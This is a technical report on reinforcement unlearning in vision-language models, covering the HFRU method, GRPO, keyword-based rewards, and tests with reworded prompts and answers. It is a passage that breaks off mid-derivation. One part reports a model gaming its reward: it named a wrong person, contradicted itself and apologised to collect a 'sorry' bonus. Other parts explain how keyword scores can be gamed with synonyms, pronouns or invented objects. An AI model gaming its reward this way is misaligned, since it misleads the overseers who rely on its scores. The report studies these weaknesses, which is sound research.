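# Reinforcement unlearning of visual concepts in vision-language models, and whether the forgetting survives paraphrase

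## Visual concepts, unlearning and the two senses of paraphrase

Machine unlearning is the removal of particular knowledge from a trained AI model without retraining it from scratch. According to *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026), Cao and Yang introduced it as a data-deletion problem for a class of statistical learners. Yao and colleagues later adapted it to models that write text. Reinforcement unlearning is a recent variant. In rough outline, researchers ask a model that takes pictures as input about, say, photographs of dogs, score each answer by how well it avoids the concept, and train the model to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) proposed one such method, HFRU, in *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, and tested it on dogs, elephants and the faces of three public figures. Whether such a model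 seems to have forgotten dogs, or only to have stopped using the word "dog", depends a good deal on how one asks and how one interprets the reply.

### From photograph to answer

A vision-language model takes an image and some text and answers in text. Most have three parts, and Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical arrangement. HFRU's main results use the smallest model in that family. The first part, the image encoder, cuts the picture into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector for each, a list of 1,280 numbers that also reflects what surrounds the square. A small connecting layer then joins the vectors of four neighbouring squares and converts the result to the length that the third part, the language decoder, uses for words. A picture 448 pixels high and wide therefore becomes 1,024 squares and then 256 vectors.

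The image vectors go into the decoder's context "like the embedding of any other token", as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) puts it. A token is a word or a piece of one, and its embedding is the vector that represents it. The decoder processes the image and question together, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. HFRU's second test model has the same three parts, but according to Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), it also takes features from three levels of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the decoder. Visual information therefore reaches the decoder by several routes, which matters for anyone trying to remove a concept.

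Qwen2.5-VL was trained on about 4.1 trillion tokens, including examples for identifying celebrities, landmarks, plants and animals. From millions of pictures paired with text, the encoder learned to give dog photographs vectors with something in common, and the decoder learned to continue from such vectors with the word "dog". Neither contains an entry labelled "dog" that one could delete. Saying that the model holds the concept means that it can mention the dog when describing a picture, answer "yes" when asked whether there is one, and tell a dog from a horse. These abilities depend on both the encoder and the decoder, and one can change while the other stays the same. The decoder might never again produce the word even though the vectors it receives still separate dogs from horses.

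A named face is a slightly different case. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset*, point out that a user who uploads a photograph has already seen the face, so stopping the model from describing it achieves nothing. They argue that the model should instead forget the person's name, address and medical history. They define unlearning for these models as forgetting knowledge tied to an image that is "irrelevant to visual attributes". By that definition, the dog case hardly counts as unlearning, since a picture is recognisable as a dog mostly by its visual attributes. Jia and colleagues take the opposite view and treat both kinds of concept as something to remove from the visual features themselves.

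### What the model should do afterwards

An unlearning experiment divides its examples into a forget set, which contains examples of the concept to be removed, and a retain set, on which the model's behaviour must stay the same. In HFRU's object experiment, the forget set contains pictures of dogs and elephants, and the retain set contains pictures of giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people.

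The usual definition of success refers to a model that nobody has built. Suppose one could go back, strike the forget set from the training data and train again. The unlearned model should then be statistically indistinguishable from this retrained one. Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, give a version with explicit tolerances. For any set R of possible outcomes (parameters and answers),

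P[retrained model falls in R] ≤ e^ε · P[unlearned model falls in R] + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. With ε and δ at zero, the two are exactly equivalent. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of text-only models and the systems around them, stress that exact unlearning means equal distributions, and that agreement on some finite list of prompts does not establish it. Jia and colleagues ask for less: given a forget-set image and a prompt, the unlearned model's answers should have approximately the same distribution as the retrained model's.

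The retraining standard is clear enough for a single record but not for a concept. Retraining without dogs would mean finding every photograph with a dog in it, every caption that mentions one and arguably a great deal of ordinary prose. Xu and colleagues note the same difficulty for facts in text-only models, since those facts may come from records that nobody can identify. In practice, the forget set is a sample of pictures that represents the concept, whether or not the model saw those pictures in training. HFRU's main results also do not include a retrained model for comparison. The retraining standard serves as a definition, while the experiments measure something easier to observe, mainly how often the answers still mention the concept.

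Jia and colleagues add two further requirements. First, performance on the retain set and on general benchmarks should barely change. Second, the model should not invent an object in place of the forgotten concept. Anything the answer confidently mentions must be in the picture, though the answer may use a broader term for it. For a picture of a dog on a sofa, "an animal on a sofa" passes, but "a rabbit on a sofa" fails because it is an object hallucination, the field's term for a confident mention of something that is not there. "It might be a rabbit" also passes, because the rule exempts anything phrased as a guess.

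This last requirement, the rule against invention, does not follow from the retraining standard and can conflict with it. A model that had never been trained on dogs might well confidently call one a fox. It would meet the retraining standard by definition but break the rule against invention. Meeting both requirements therefore takes a model that behaves somewhat better than one that never learned the concept.

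An example from Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *SAUCE*, shows the difference between forgetting too much and forgetting well. They wanted a model to forget fish and showed it a picture of a fish that also contained a person, a hand and a tree. Existing methods tended to make the model refuse to describe the picture. With their method, which dampens selected features inside the image encoder while the model runs, the model still described the person, hand and tree, but called the fish "a large odd-shaped object" or "a piece of art or a sculpture". The first description would satisfy the rule against invention, but the second would break it if stated as fact, because a fish is not a kind of sculpture.

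### Why remove a concept, and why not retrain

Researchers most often cite privacy as the reason for unlearning. European data-protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and Ma and colleagues describe a case in which someone photographs a passer-by, or takes a still from a security camera, and a model supplies the stranger's address or telephone number. Copyright is another reason. Li and colleagues want to keep elements of copyrighted images out of a model's descriptions, along with private attributes, gore and explicit content. The legal pressure is real but unsettled. Xu and colleagues cite newspapers' suits against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles, and a fine of 15 million euros that Italy's data-protection authority imposed on OpenAI in 2024, which a court later overturned. No one has a legal claim to have dogs removed from a model, but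 dogs are a convenient test case because there are plenty of labelled pictures and the answers are easy to check.

Retraining would be the cleanest remedy, but hardly anyone proposes it for models of this size because the training data run to trillions of tokens and each new request would require retraining again. Ma and colleagues call it unrealistic for vision-language models for these reasons. By comparison, HFRU's training for dogs and elephants took a little over twelve hours on four GPUs.

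### The earlier objectives

Five older training objectives, all first designed for text-only models, serve as comparisons later in this report. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, changing the model's parameters to make the recorded answers to forget-set questions less likely. Gradient difference does the same but adds ordinary training on the retain set. In Ma and colleagues' notation, it minimises −L(forget set) + L(retain set), where L is the usual training loss. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also lowers the probability of the forget-set answers but, unlike gradient ascent, gives an example less weight as its answer becomes less probable than it was under the original model. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for answer length instead. Representation misdirection (RMU) changes the model's internal activations, pushing those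 for forget-set examples towards a fixed random vector and keeping those for retain-set examples close to their original values.

Unlike the five, reinforcement methods start from answers the model has just produced, so the model's choice of words becomes a separate problem.

### One dog, two kinds of rewording

A model trained to forget dogs with the prompt "Please describe this image" might be shown a photograph of a golden retriever on a beach. A paraphrase could undo the forgetting in two ways.

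In one sense of paraphrase, the user rewords the question. Jia and colleagues test this with "Write a caption for this image in detail", which asks for much the same thing in different words. If the model now mentions the dog, its forgetting applied only to one form of the question. Researchers usually call these reworded questions paraphrased prompts. The test matters because users can ask the same question in many ways, which Ma and colleagues give as a reason for tougher evaluation.

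In the other sense of paraphrase, the question stays the same and the model's answer changes, for example from "a dog on a beach" to "a golden retriever on a beach". HFRU's training penalises a fixed list of dog words that includes "puppy", "labrador" and "poodle" but not "retriever". The new answer therefore incurs no penalty, even though a reader learns more from it than from the old one. This off-list rewording comes from a different kind of fault, because the score penalised certain words when the aim was to remove the information.

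A model can pass either test and fail the other. Jia and colleagues found that after gradient ascent training, a model avoided mentioning the forgotten animals in every test picture under the original question, but in only 17.5% of them under the reworded one. (The perfect score was unimpressive, since the same model named the retained objects in only about 8% of their pictures.) Conversely, a model might reply "a golden retriever" however the question is phrased, and a scorer that looks for listed words would record complete forgetting each time. HFRU's forgetting score looks for the target word and its listed synonyms, so a good result on reworded questions cannot by itself rule out reworded answers, and a person or another model has to read the answers for meaning.

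The questions so far have all been open ones, where the model has to describe or name what is in the picture. A yes/no question supplies the name, and the model only has to judge whether it fits, as in "Is there any dog in the image?" or, for a face, "Is the person in the image Alex Ferguson?" Papers call open questions generative and yes/no questions discriminative. Turning an open question into a yes/no question does more than reword it, because the model no longer has to produce the name. A model that has stopped producing a name may still answer correctly when the question includes it.

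Gradient ascent on faces looks like an example of this. By Jia and colleagues' count, the trained model omitted the forgotten names in 100% of answers to the original question and about 92% of answers to the reworded one. On the yes/no question, it answered anything other than "yes" only about 5% of the time. Recognition may have survived the unlearning, but the yes/no scores can't establish that. Each question names the person actually shown, and the scoring counts "yes" as correct on the retain set and any other answer as forgetting on the forget set. A model that said "yes" to every question would therefore get full marks for retention and none for forgetting, without recognising anybody. Separating recognition from a habit of agreeing would also require questions about people who are not in the picture.

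## How scored answers train a model to forget

HFRU trains models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced to improve a language model's mathematics. GRPO needs only a way to score the model's answers, rather than written examples of good ones. Scoring is easy for forgetting, because a program can search each answer for the word "dog".

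### One round of GRPO

Suppose the prompt is a photograph of a dog on a sofa with the request "Please describe this image". In each round the model answers it several times, choosing words at random according to their probabilities, so the answers usually differ. Shao and colleagues drew 64 answers per question. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, applied GRPO to unlearning in text-only models and drew 8. Jia and colleagues drew 5.

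A scoring function then gives each answer a number, its reward. For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / (std(r₁, …, r_G) + c),

where std is the standard deviation and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The simplest scoring rule for unlearning gives 1 to an answer that contains no forbidden term and 0 to any other. PURGE, a text-only method, uses this rule (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026, *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*). Within a group of answers, the rarer outcome always gets the advantage of larger magnitude. If four of five answers say "dog" and the fifth describes "an animal on a sofa", the mean score is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the fifth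 answer gets an advantage of +2 and the others get −0.5 each. Later in training, when four of the five avoid the word, those four get +0.5 each and the one that uses it gets −2.

An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also compares each answer's score with an expected score, but it estimates the expected score with a second network, typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO uses the group's average instead, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the memory saved as a main attraction. Because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, scores of 0.500 and 0.504 produce almost the same advantages as scores of 0 and 1, so noise in the scorer can affect training. Balbastre and colleagues therefore rounded one of their scores, a classifier's estimate of whether an answer was a refusal, to two decimals.

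The advantage is calculated for a whole answer, but training changes the probabilities of single tokens, so every token in an answer gets the same advantage. In the example, "sofa" gets +2 along with "animal", although it didn't affect the score. If "sofa" also appears in the four losing answers, at −0.5 each, its upward and downward updates roughly cancel, and training mainly makes "animal" more likely and "dog" less likely.

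For each token, the algorithm compares its probability under the model as it now stands with its probability under the model that produced the answers:

ρ = π_new(token | prompt, earlier tokens) / π_old(token | prompt, earlier tokens).

It then tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − w, 1 + w) · A ).

Here clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit, and w is the distance from 1 to each limit, 0.2 in Balbastre and colleagues' runs. For this batch of answers, raising the probability of "animal", which has a positive advantage, increases the objective only until the ratio reaches 1.2. Lowering the probability of "dog" increases it only until the ratio reaches 0.8. Taking the minimum ensures that the objective still corrects a token whose probability has moved the wrong way, for instance if "dog" has become more likely.

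The clipping limits the size of each update because a handful of answers is weak evidence, and a large step based on them could damage the model. It also means that the probability of a rare word rises slowly. If "animal" has a probability of 0.02 where the model would normally write "dog", and that probability grows by 20% each round, it takes about 18 rounds to reach 0.5.

Many small steps can still carry a model a long way, perhaps into broken grammar or a stock reply that happens to score well. GRPO therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is a frozen copy from some earlier point. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

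KL(π_new ‖ π_ref) = the average of log( π_new(y) / π_ref(y) ) over answers y drawn from π_new.

It is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the new model shifts towards answers that were unlikely under the reference. Shao and colleagues estimate it token by token as π_ref/π_new − log(π_ref/π_new) − 1, which is never negative. The full objective, averaged over the tokens of each answer and then over the group, is

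min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − w, 1 + w) · A ) − β · KL(π_new ‖ π_ref).

The weight β sets how strongly the reference constrains the model. Shao and colleagues used 0.04, as did Balbastre and colleagues. Jia and colleagues used 0.01, which constrains the model less.

Zaradoukas and colleagues use the same divergence to limit collateral damage. They prove that the average of any quality score between 0 and 1 changes by at most √(KL/2), which is 0.16 for the divergence of about 0.05 that they report. But the guarantee covers only the kind of question used to measure the divergence. PURGE trains the model on questions about the person it should forget, so a small penalty during training is little evidence of how its answers on other subjects change. This is less of a problem for HFRU, because its training also includes retain-set pictures.

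### When every answer says "dog"

If all five answers mention the dog, each scores 0 under PURGE's rule, so the mean and every advantage are also 0, and the model learns nothing about avoiding the word. Without the constant c, the formula would divide zero by zero, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual practice of setting the advantage to zero in that case. Only the KL penalty still acts on this prompt, and it pulls the model back towards the reference.

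Balbastre and colleagues call this a support limitation, meaning that GRPO can strengthen only the kinds of answer that the model already gives occasionally. The limit comes from sampling, since the objective itself would allow much more. Jia and colleagues cite a standard result that the ideal model under a reward R and a KL weight β gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β). With their β of 0.01, a bonus of 0.5 would multiply an answer's weight by e⁵⁰, enough to make a one-in-a-billion answer dominate. (GRPO rescales rewards, so the exact factor would differ.) But the bonus has no effect on training if that answer never appears in a sampled group.

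The problem's severity depends on how often the model already avoids the word. If each answer independently avoids it with probability p, a group of G answers contains both outcomes with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. Before any unlearning, HFRU's two test models left out the animal's name in 5% and 1.5% of their descriptions of forget-set pictures. At those rates, about 23% and 7% of five-answer groups would contain a difference to learn from. The rate varies between pictures and is probably much lower for a clear photograph of a dog than for a crude cartoon. Larger groups help, but not enough when the behaviour is very rare. At p = 0.001, only about 3% of 32-answer groups would contain both outcomes.

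Balbastre and colleagues watch for this during training by tracking the share of groups whose rewards differ, which they call the active-group rate. They stop a run if this rate averages 5% or less over the first pass through the data. *DAPO* (2025) describes a partial remedy for mathematics, which is to draw more prompts than needed and discard those whose answers are all right or all wrong. This keeps the batches useful, but it cannot help with a prompt the model never answers well.

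A supervised first stage addresses the cause by fine-tuning the model on written example answers until it sometimes produces the desired kind of answer, which GRPO can then reinforce. Balbastre and colleagues stop this stage once more than a tenth of sampled answers earn full marks. Their larger models then learned in settings where most had learned nothing without this stage.

Pretrained vision-language models rarely refuse questions about private facts, but they can be made to do so without written answers. In *ASRU*, Guang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's average internal activations for synthetic faces it could not have seen before, and subtracted the average for the forget set. They then altered a single weight matrix to shift the activations for forget-set inputs in the direction of this difference. The altered model refused as intended, but it also refused questions it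 should have answered, so they used GRPO to teach it more precisely which questions to refuse.

Some models can be trained without any first stage. Zaradoukas and colleagues started GRPO directly from the original model, and the average reward still rose during training. The term "cold start" can be confusing here because Jia and colleagues use it for their supervised first stage, whereas Balbastre and colleagues use it for runs without one.

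### HFRU's first stage

In their first stage, Jia and colleagues train the image encoder on false captions to break the link between a picture and its label before GRPO begins. They do not cite the support limit as a reason for this stage.

First, the original model describes each forget-set picture. A program then replaces "dog" and its synonyms with the name of another animal, picked at random, so that a caption about a dog's face becomes one about a rabbit's face. For faces, Jia and colleagues swap in a name from the retain set, so a photograph of Alex Ferguson might be captioned with Arsène Wenger's name. A text model, Qwen3-8B, corrects the grammar, with instructions to leave the wording alone. They then mix the altered captions with ordinary retain-set examples and fine-tune the encoder to make all of them more probable.

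The first stage trains the model to make the kind of error that the method's own rule against invention forbids. After this stage alone, Qwen2.5-VL-3B omitted the forgotten animals from 71% of its test descriptions, but 29% of the descriptions confidently named a wrong animal. On faces, 87% of answers named a wrong person. The second stage has to correct these errors. Still, a model that sometimes writes "dog" and sometimes "rabbit" gives GRPO more varied answers to compare, so the first stage probably also eases the support limit, whatever its intended purpose.

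### HFRU's second stage

The second stage uses GRPO with a score that subtracts points for each listed dog word and adds a bonus for a broader term such as "animal". An answer about a retain-set picture instead scores 1 if it contains a retained word, such as "horse", and 0 otherwise. Before unlearning, Qwen2.5-VL-3B already named the retained objects in about 96% of its descriptions. By the same arithmetic as before, some 80% of retain-set groups would consist entirely of 1s and provide no training signal. The retain score therefore mostly affects training when the model starts to lose something it should keep.

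HFRU is less exposed to the support limit than PURGE because its penalty counts occurrences. Five descriptions may all mention the dog, but some will mention it once and others three times, and GRPO reinforces those with fewer mentions. The word can therefore become less frequent before any answer omits it. This helps less with faces, since a reply to "What's the name of the person in this image?" will often give the name just once.

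Jia and colleagues freeze the language decoder throughout this stage and train only the image encoder, so that the forgetting reaches the visual features. The encoder can be trained this way because the probability of "dog" depends on the image vectors as well as on the decoder's own parameters. The training software calculates how a small change in the vectors would affect that probability, and then how a small change in the encoder would affect the vectors. Because the decoder is frozen, an update can favour "animal" over "dog" only by changing the vectors the decoder receives.

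Their paper does not specify which model is the reference for the KL penalty, which matters after a first stage like this one. If the reference is the original model, the penalty pulls descriptions back towards "dog", but if it is a copy made after the first stage, the penalty pulls them partly towards "rabbit".

### Data and settings

The object experiment uses PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven categories. Jia and colleagues kept all the sketches out of training as a separate test and split the other pictures four to one between training and testing. The face experiment uses 500 pictures each of ten people from VGGFace2, which covers more than 9,000 people. The model must forget Alex Ferguson, Chris Christie and George Osborne and still recognise the other seven, including Arsène Wenger, Shinzō Abe and Viktor Orbán.

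Jia and colleagues chose the ten only from people whom Qwen2.5-VL-3B correctly identified in more than 400 pictures, so the experiment tests this model on faces it recognized unusually well. That made the forgetting harder, and they trained the model for twenty passes through the first-stage data instead of the two they used everywhere else.

| Setting | Dogs and elephants (PACS) | Faces (VGGFace2) |
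|---|---|---|
| Passes in stage 1 | 2 | 20 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 2 for Qwen3-VL-4B |
| Passes in stage 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Learning rate, both stages | 0.000003 | 0.000003 |
| Penalty per listed word | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Bonus for a broader term | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| KL weight β | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Time for stage 1 | about 10 minutes | about 1 hour |
| Time for stage 2 | about 12 hours | about 6 hours |

All the training ran on four Nvidia A800 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. The project took around 15 days of computing, including failed trials and side experiments.

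Qwen3-VL-4B needed a different first stage for faces. Even before unlearning, it named the three forget-set people in only about a third of their test pictures, and when it failed to recognise a face it tended to give a wrong name instead of saying that it couldn't identify the person. GRPO alone did little to change this. The reward for this task included a bonus for the word "sorry", and the model began to name a wrong person, contradict itself and then apologise, which earned the bonus without a proper refusal. Jia and colleagues therefore replaced some of the first-stage answers with a plain statement that the model could not identify the person, and trained the whole model in that stage, including the decoder. With these changes, 1% of answers confidently named a wrong person, compared with 66% before unlearning and 58% after GRPO alone. HFRU is therefore an encoder-only method in just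 three of its four combinations of model and task.

On the other tasks, how much the first stage helps depends on the question. For dogs and elephants, GRPO alone already led Qwen2.5-VL-3B to omit the forgotten animals from 97.75% of its descriptions, and both stages together reached 99.25%. The scores move in steps of a quarter of a percentage point, which implies about 400 test pictures and a gap of six. A gap that small could be chance, and Jia and colleagues report no error bars, citing the cost of repeated training. For faces, the same model omitted the forgotten names in 99.67% of answers to the original question with or without the first stage. The difference was much larger on yes/no questions about the forgotten people, where the model gave an answer other than "yes" about 50% of the time after GRPO alone and about 96% after both stages.

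## Penalising forbidden keywords

Keyword scores, such as PURGE's reward and the penalty in HFRU's second stage, depend on matching an answer against a fixed list of words and phrases. A short program can compute them without the training data or a second model to judge the answer. But two answers with the same matches get the same score whatever they mean, which limits what a model can learn from these scores.

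### From matches to a score

PURGE dates from January 2026. In July, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2026) compared PURGE's score with two alternatives, again on text-only models. The paper's notation also fits HFRU. Suppose the list has m items. Let nⱼ(y) be the number of times item j occurs in the answer y, and let N(y) be the total over all items.

In this notation, PURGE's binary reward is

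R(y) = 1 if N(y) = 0, and 0 otherwise.

A forbidden item can consist of several words, and an answer is penalised only if it contains all of them. If "rich man" is on the list, an answer that mentions only "man" still scores 1.

HFRU subtracts a fixed amount for every match:

R(y) = −λ · N(y),

with λ at 0.3 for animals and 0.6 for faces. The exponential reward also uses the total but keeps the score between 0 and 1:

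R(y) = exp(−N(y)/τ).

The constant τ sets how quickly the score falls. At 0.5, the value that worked best in the July experiments, one match cuts the score from 1 to about 0.14, and a second cuts it to about 0.02. Most of the drop comes with the first match, so this reward behaves more like PURGE's than HFRU's.

The PageRank reward gives each item its own weight, so that naming Stephen King costs more than naming one of his minor works. To find the weights, Zaradoukas and colleagues convert every item on the list into a vector with a sentence encoder, a model that places phrases of similar meaning close together, and link each item to its nearest neighbours. They then run PageRank, the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages. An imaginary walker follows the links at random, favouring those between more similar items, and now and then jumps back to the target's name. Items that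 the walker visits often get a high weight wⱼ, and the reward is

R(y) = max(0, 1 − the sum of wⱼ over the items that appear in y).

An answer containing two central items, each weighted 0.9, scores 0, while one containing two peripheral items, each weighted 0.1, scores 0.8. The raw weights were concentrated in a few items. For King, five of the 61 items held 34% of the total. The best-performing variant spreads the weights more evenly.

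GRPO rescales scores within each group, so penalty weights of 0.3 and 0.6 would produce nearly identical advantages if the penalty were the only term in HFRU's score. The weight matters only because it sets the size of the penalty for a listed word relative to the bonus for a broader term.

When the score counts each use of a forbidden keyword, GRPO may first reinforce replacing repeated keywords with pronouns. For example, "A dog lies on a sofa. The dog is asleep" scores −0.6, while "A dog lies on a sofa. It is asleep" scores −0.3 and reveals just as much.

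### Making the list

Zaradoukas and colleagues build PURGE's lists from the model's own answers to questions in RWKU, a benchmark for making text models forget famous people. From the answers about each person, GPT-4 extracts the names, titles, places and other terms that characterise them. The researchers check the results by hand and keep the 50 most descriptive items. They instruct GPT-4 to avoid generic terms such as "book", "author" and "person", so that ordinary vocabulary is not penalised. As a result, "the American author of a novel about a telekinetic schoolgirl" may well match nothing on the list, although many readers would recognise Stephen King. The researchers acknowledge that their reward does not directly capture paraphrases beyond the extracted items.

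Jia and colleagues wrote HFRU's keyword lists by hand. The dog list has 27 entries besides "dog", including "canine", "pooch", "pupper" and around fifteen breeds. The elephant list has only one entry besides "elephant", and for people the program checks only for the surname.

| Concept to forget | Words on the list | Examples of wording not on it |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | "dog" and 27 others | "spaniel", "dalmatian", "pug" |
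| Elephant | "elephant", "mammoth" | "pachyderm", "a grey animal with a trunk and tusks" |
| Alex Ferguson | "Ferguson" | "Sir Alex", "the former Manchester United manager" |
| Chris Christie | "Christie" | "the former governor of New Jersey" |
| George Osborne | "Osborne" | "the former British chancellor" |

The only plurals on the dog list are "puppies" and "huskies", which do not contain their singular forms. This suggests that the program matches strings of letters, in which case "dog" would also catch "dogs" and "bulldog". The published formula, however, counts whole tokens, and neither method would catch "spaniel".

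How much the gaps matter depends on the question. HFRU's face training asks for the person's name, and few models would answer that by describing the person's job. They would be more likely to do so if a user asked what the man in the picture is known for.

Jia and colleagues count the hand-made lists as a limitation of their method because someone has to write new ones for every application. More effort would close some gaps, such as a missing "spaniel", but a description can identify a dog without naming it, as in "the animal barking at the postman". Adding "barking" to the list would penalise true statements about the picture that the model should be free to make.

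### Results with keyword scores

RWKU tests forgetting with fill-in-the-blank sentences from a person's Wikipedia page, direct questions, and adversarial prompts designed to elicit the facts, for instance through role play or another language. Each score is roughly the share of the correct answer's words that the reply reproduces in the right order, so a lower score means more forgetting. Both papers used Phi-3-Mini, a text-only model with 3.8 billion parameters, and made it forget one person at a time, for 20 people.

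| Model | Fill in the blank | Questions | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: original | 0.483 | 0.523 | 0.601 |
| January: PURGE | 0.428 | 0.422 | 0.481 |
| January: NPO | 0.296 | 0.257 | 0.369 |
| July: original | 0.657 | 0.539 | 0.629 |
| July: binary (PURGE) | 0.372 | 0.365 | 0.408 |
| July: exponential | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.417 |
| July: PageRank, evened out | 0.346 | 0.350 | 0.390 |

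In the January experiments, PURGE lowered the three scores by a modest 6 to 12 points. NPO, the older objective, lowered them by 19 to 27 points, but it also lost 7 to 8 points on questions about related subjects, where PURGE's results barely changed. PURGE's accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 0.680 to 0.644, but its factual recall on another test rose by four points. PURGE used about one twenty-second as much training text per person as NPO.

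Two other measurements from the same paper suggest that PURGE changed the model's answers more than its knowledge. One measures how unpredictable existing passages about the forgotten person are to the model, which should rise if the model has lost the information. This score rose from 40.04 to 40.26 with PURGE, compared with 44.75 with NPO. The other uses TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, for which researchers can train a comparison model without the forget set. A ratio that compares the model's probabilities for false and true answers was 0.475 before unlearning, 0.484 after PURGE and 0.627 for the comparison model. PURGE therefore closed about 6% of the gap between the original model and the comparison model. Zaradoukas and colleagues call this performance competitive, and several older methods did no better, but it is still far from forgetting.

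The July scores aren't comparable with January's, although they look much better. The unmodified model scored 0.657 on the fill-in-the-blank test in July and 0.483 in January, and the July paper does not explain the difference. Within the July experiments, the fairest summary is the average percentage reduction relative to the original model. After 1,500 training steps it was 40.2% for the evened-out PageRank reward, 37.1% for the binary reward and 35.1% for the exponential one. PageRank had already reached 37.1% at step 500, which is the basis for the claim of threefold faster forgetting.

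Only one variant of one reward produced that speed-up. The exponential reward finished slightly behind the binary one on all three tests, even with τ tuned on those tests, although the abstract of *Beyond Binary Rewards* says that both new rewards consistently outperform the binary one. The researchers also picked the evened-out PageRank variant from several based on the same benchmark. With raw PageRank weights, the three scores average 0.381, compared with 0.382 for the binary reward. Scores also varied widely between people, with standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.22, so the ranking could change with a different set of people. All three rewards had similar side effects. General abilities fell by about two points at most, but fill-in-the-blank scores on related subjects dropped by 13 to 15 points.

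The nearest evidence for vision-language models comes from Jia and colleagues, who trained HFRU without its penalty and changed nothing else. The share of descriptions that omitted the forgotten animals fell from 99.25% to 78.75%. On faces, the model still omitted the names in 99.67% of answers to the open question, but the share of answers other than "yes" to yes/no questions fell from about 96% to 51%. The penalty clearly has some effect, though the omission rates come from searching for the same words that the penalty targets.

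### What PURGE's decay theorem bounds

PURGE comes with a mathematical guarantee that forbidden words become geometrically rarer. Let p_t be the probability, averaged over the training questions, that the model's answer after t updates contains a listed item. Zaradoukas and colleagues state that

p_T ≤ (1 − ηw)^T · p₀,

where η is the step size and w is the clipping limit. This probability covers the listed items and the training questions, and nothing else. It is compatible with a model that reveals everything in off-list words, or that names the person as soon as a user rewords the question. The paper's conclusion mentions bounds showing that forgetting generalises beyond the training prompts, but this theorem provides none.

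A more general version of the theorem assumes that each update also mixes in a fraction of the original model's behaviour. The researchers consider this a better description of real training, since noise and the KL penalty pull the model back towards that behaviour. In this version, the chance of a forbidden word ends up no higher than in the original model, which would also be true of a model that had forgotten nothing.

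The proof also assumes that every update multiplies the probability of every forbidden answer by at most 1 − ηw, which GRPO doesn't guarantee. Clipping limits the incentive for large updates but doesn't set a minimum size. For example, when every sampled answer contains a forbidden word, the binary reward does nothing to lower the probability of those answers. Even if the assumption held, the bound would be very loose. With a typical learning rate of one millionth as η and a clipping limit of 0.2 as w, it would take about 3.5 million updates for the bound to halve. The researchers cite the rising average reward during training as empirical support, but this shows only that the model got better at avoiding the listed items on its training questions, which could happen whether or not the proof is sound.

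### Answers that the score cannot tell apart

All four scores have the form R(y) = g(n₁(y), …, n_m(y)), where g is a fixed function. It may use information about the list, such as PageRank weights, but it uses nothing from the answer except the match counts. Two answers y and z with the same count for every item therefore get the same reward. GRPO calculates advantages from the rewards alone, so if y and z are in the same group, they also get the same advantage, however much their meanings differ.

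No choice of g can avoid this. Zaradoukas and colleagues define a verifiable reward as one that may depend on the answer only through its matches. The sentence encoder used in the PageRank reward does not help, because it compares the listed items only with one another, not with the words of the answer.

Suppose a model describes a photograph of a spaniel five times. One answer says "dog" twice, one says "puppy" once, and the other three call it "an animal", "a rabbit" and "a spaniel". With HFRU's penalty of 0.3 and no bonus for broader terms, the mean score is −0.18 and the standard deviation is 0.24. The last two columns show the advantages these answers would receive under the binary and exponential rewards.

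| Word in the answer | Matches | HFRU penalty | Advantage | Advantage, binary | Advantage, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog", twice | 2 | −0.6 | −1.75 | −1.22 | −1.35 |
| "puppy" | 1 | −0.3 | −0.50 | −1.22 | −1.09 |
| "animal" | 0 | 0 | +0.75 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| "rabbit" | 0 | 0 | +0.75 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| "spaniel" | 0 | 0 | +0.75 | +0.82 | +0.81 |

The rewards treat "dog" and "puppy" differently, but each gives "animal", "rabbit" and "spaniel" the same score. "Animal" is the kind of answer an experimenter would hope for, "rabbit" is an object hallucination, and "spaniel" is more specific than "dog". An empty reply would also earn that score, because it contains no forbidden keywords.

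Some of the sample answers in the PURGE paper show the same insensitivity to meaning in a text-only model. Asked for Stephen King's first novel, the original model correctly named *Carrie*, while the trained one answered *The Sun Also Rises*, by Ernest Hemingway. The trained model gave the singer Marie Osmond's debut single as "Paper Rosie" instead of "Paper Roses", close enough that a reader could easily guess the right title. Asked for the pen name of the man who wrote *The Stand*, it replied "Stephen King", the name it was supposed to avoid. These are selected examples and don't show how common such answers are.

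### Where the lost probability goes

If training makes "dog" rare, other answers have to become more common, and the KL penalty helps to determine which. For a single prompt, an ideal learner would choose the probabilities π(y) that maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

which is the average reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model. To find the maximum, define

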